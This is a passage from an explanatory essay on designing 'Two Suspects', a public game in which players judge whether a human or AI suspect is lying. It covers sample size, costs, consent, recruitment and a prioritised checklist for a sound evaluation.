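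The report on Two Suspects might state that eight drama students had an hour to study the case, earned a bonus whenever a player believed them, and could keep notes on screen. It should give the students' average reply time and length next to the model's. Another condition could slow the model to human speed, as one of the persuasion experiments did, but this would require about 900 more games.

Eight people are also a small sample of liars, however many games they play. If one of them is very bad at lying, an eighth of the human results suffer. The repeat-player formula applies to them too, with m at about 225, the number of games each suspect plays out of the 900. If their ρ were also 0.04, the 900 games would be worth about 90 independent ones, treating each game as one suspect's result. Recruiting 80 suspects for shorter shifts would cost the same in wages, and the formula would then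 divide the number of games by just under 2 instead of about 10. However, the owners would have to train ten times as many people.

Companies don't always report such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three AI developers against the STREAM standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few did not appear at all.

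### What the stricter design costs

The human suspects are a large expense. Their 900 games take 90 hours of play over 56 opening hours, so fewer than two pairs are busy on average. To keep waits short, the owners have four pairs on duty. Their 448 hours of work cost $6,720 at $15 an hour. The panel is a separate expense. Strange and colleagues put the cost of hiring 1,000 people for ten minutes on Mechanical Turk at more than $1,200 at the US minimum wage, plus a 40% fee, and a randomly recruited panel would probably cost more.

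Some visitors will leave at the consent screen. The screen has to state that the site saves their messages, copying and tab switches, and that researchers may publish the transcripts. Xu and Malkin told their participants that the recording included everything they typed. Two Suspects doesn't need to record every keystroke, so it can collect less. Players may insult the paid suspects, so the suspects also need to consent and should be able to end a game.

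Players know that one suspect will lie, so the lie doesn't deceive them about the real world. The site can also tell everyone that the suspects may be people or AIs. As at Stranger Chat, though, the results won't show how well people do when they aren't on their guard. Hiding the purpose would bring the game closer to everyday life, but the owners would be deceiving the public and would have to explain this to every player afterwards, including those who had already left the site.

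These restrictions make the game duller, because players have to wait for their suspects, can't visit in the morning, and have no leaderboard. Suppose the strict version attracts 1,200 players against the tested model and a livelier one would have attracted 12,000. The margin of error grows from 0.9 to 2.8 points, but the strict version is still better if it removes a 4-point bias. However, a dull game may keep mainly the people who want to help science, which would make the players less typical. The owners could save the leaderboard and the jokes for later games, where they can't affect the main result.

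They may also fail to recruit 2,400 new players in two weeks. The volunteer pool that Strange and colleagues describe typically supplied about 400 people to a study in 30 days, while the website Jun and colleagues used attracted about 1,000 a day. If few people come, it is better to drop the reference model and the weak bot's extra games than to leave the main comparison too small.

### A checklist, best value first

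1. Write down the claim, the main analysis and the closing date. This takes an afternoon.
2. Save every start, exit and verdict, with the time and condition. Nobody can reconstruct these later.
3. Use a dated snapshot and log every change to the model or the site.
4. Draw each player's condition at random, with fixed odds.
5. Report first games separately from later ones.
6. Run a weak bot in about one game in eight. It costs almost nothing in computing time.
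7. Ask for age, AI use and previous play before the draw, and ask players not to use AI.
8. Keep a reference model with public weights running, especially if the game will return.
9. Pay human suspects. If the claim compares the model with people, this moves to the top of the list.
10. Pay for a sampled panel if the claim gives a percentage for the whole public.
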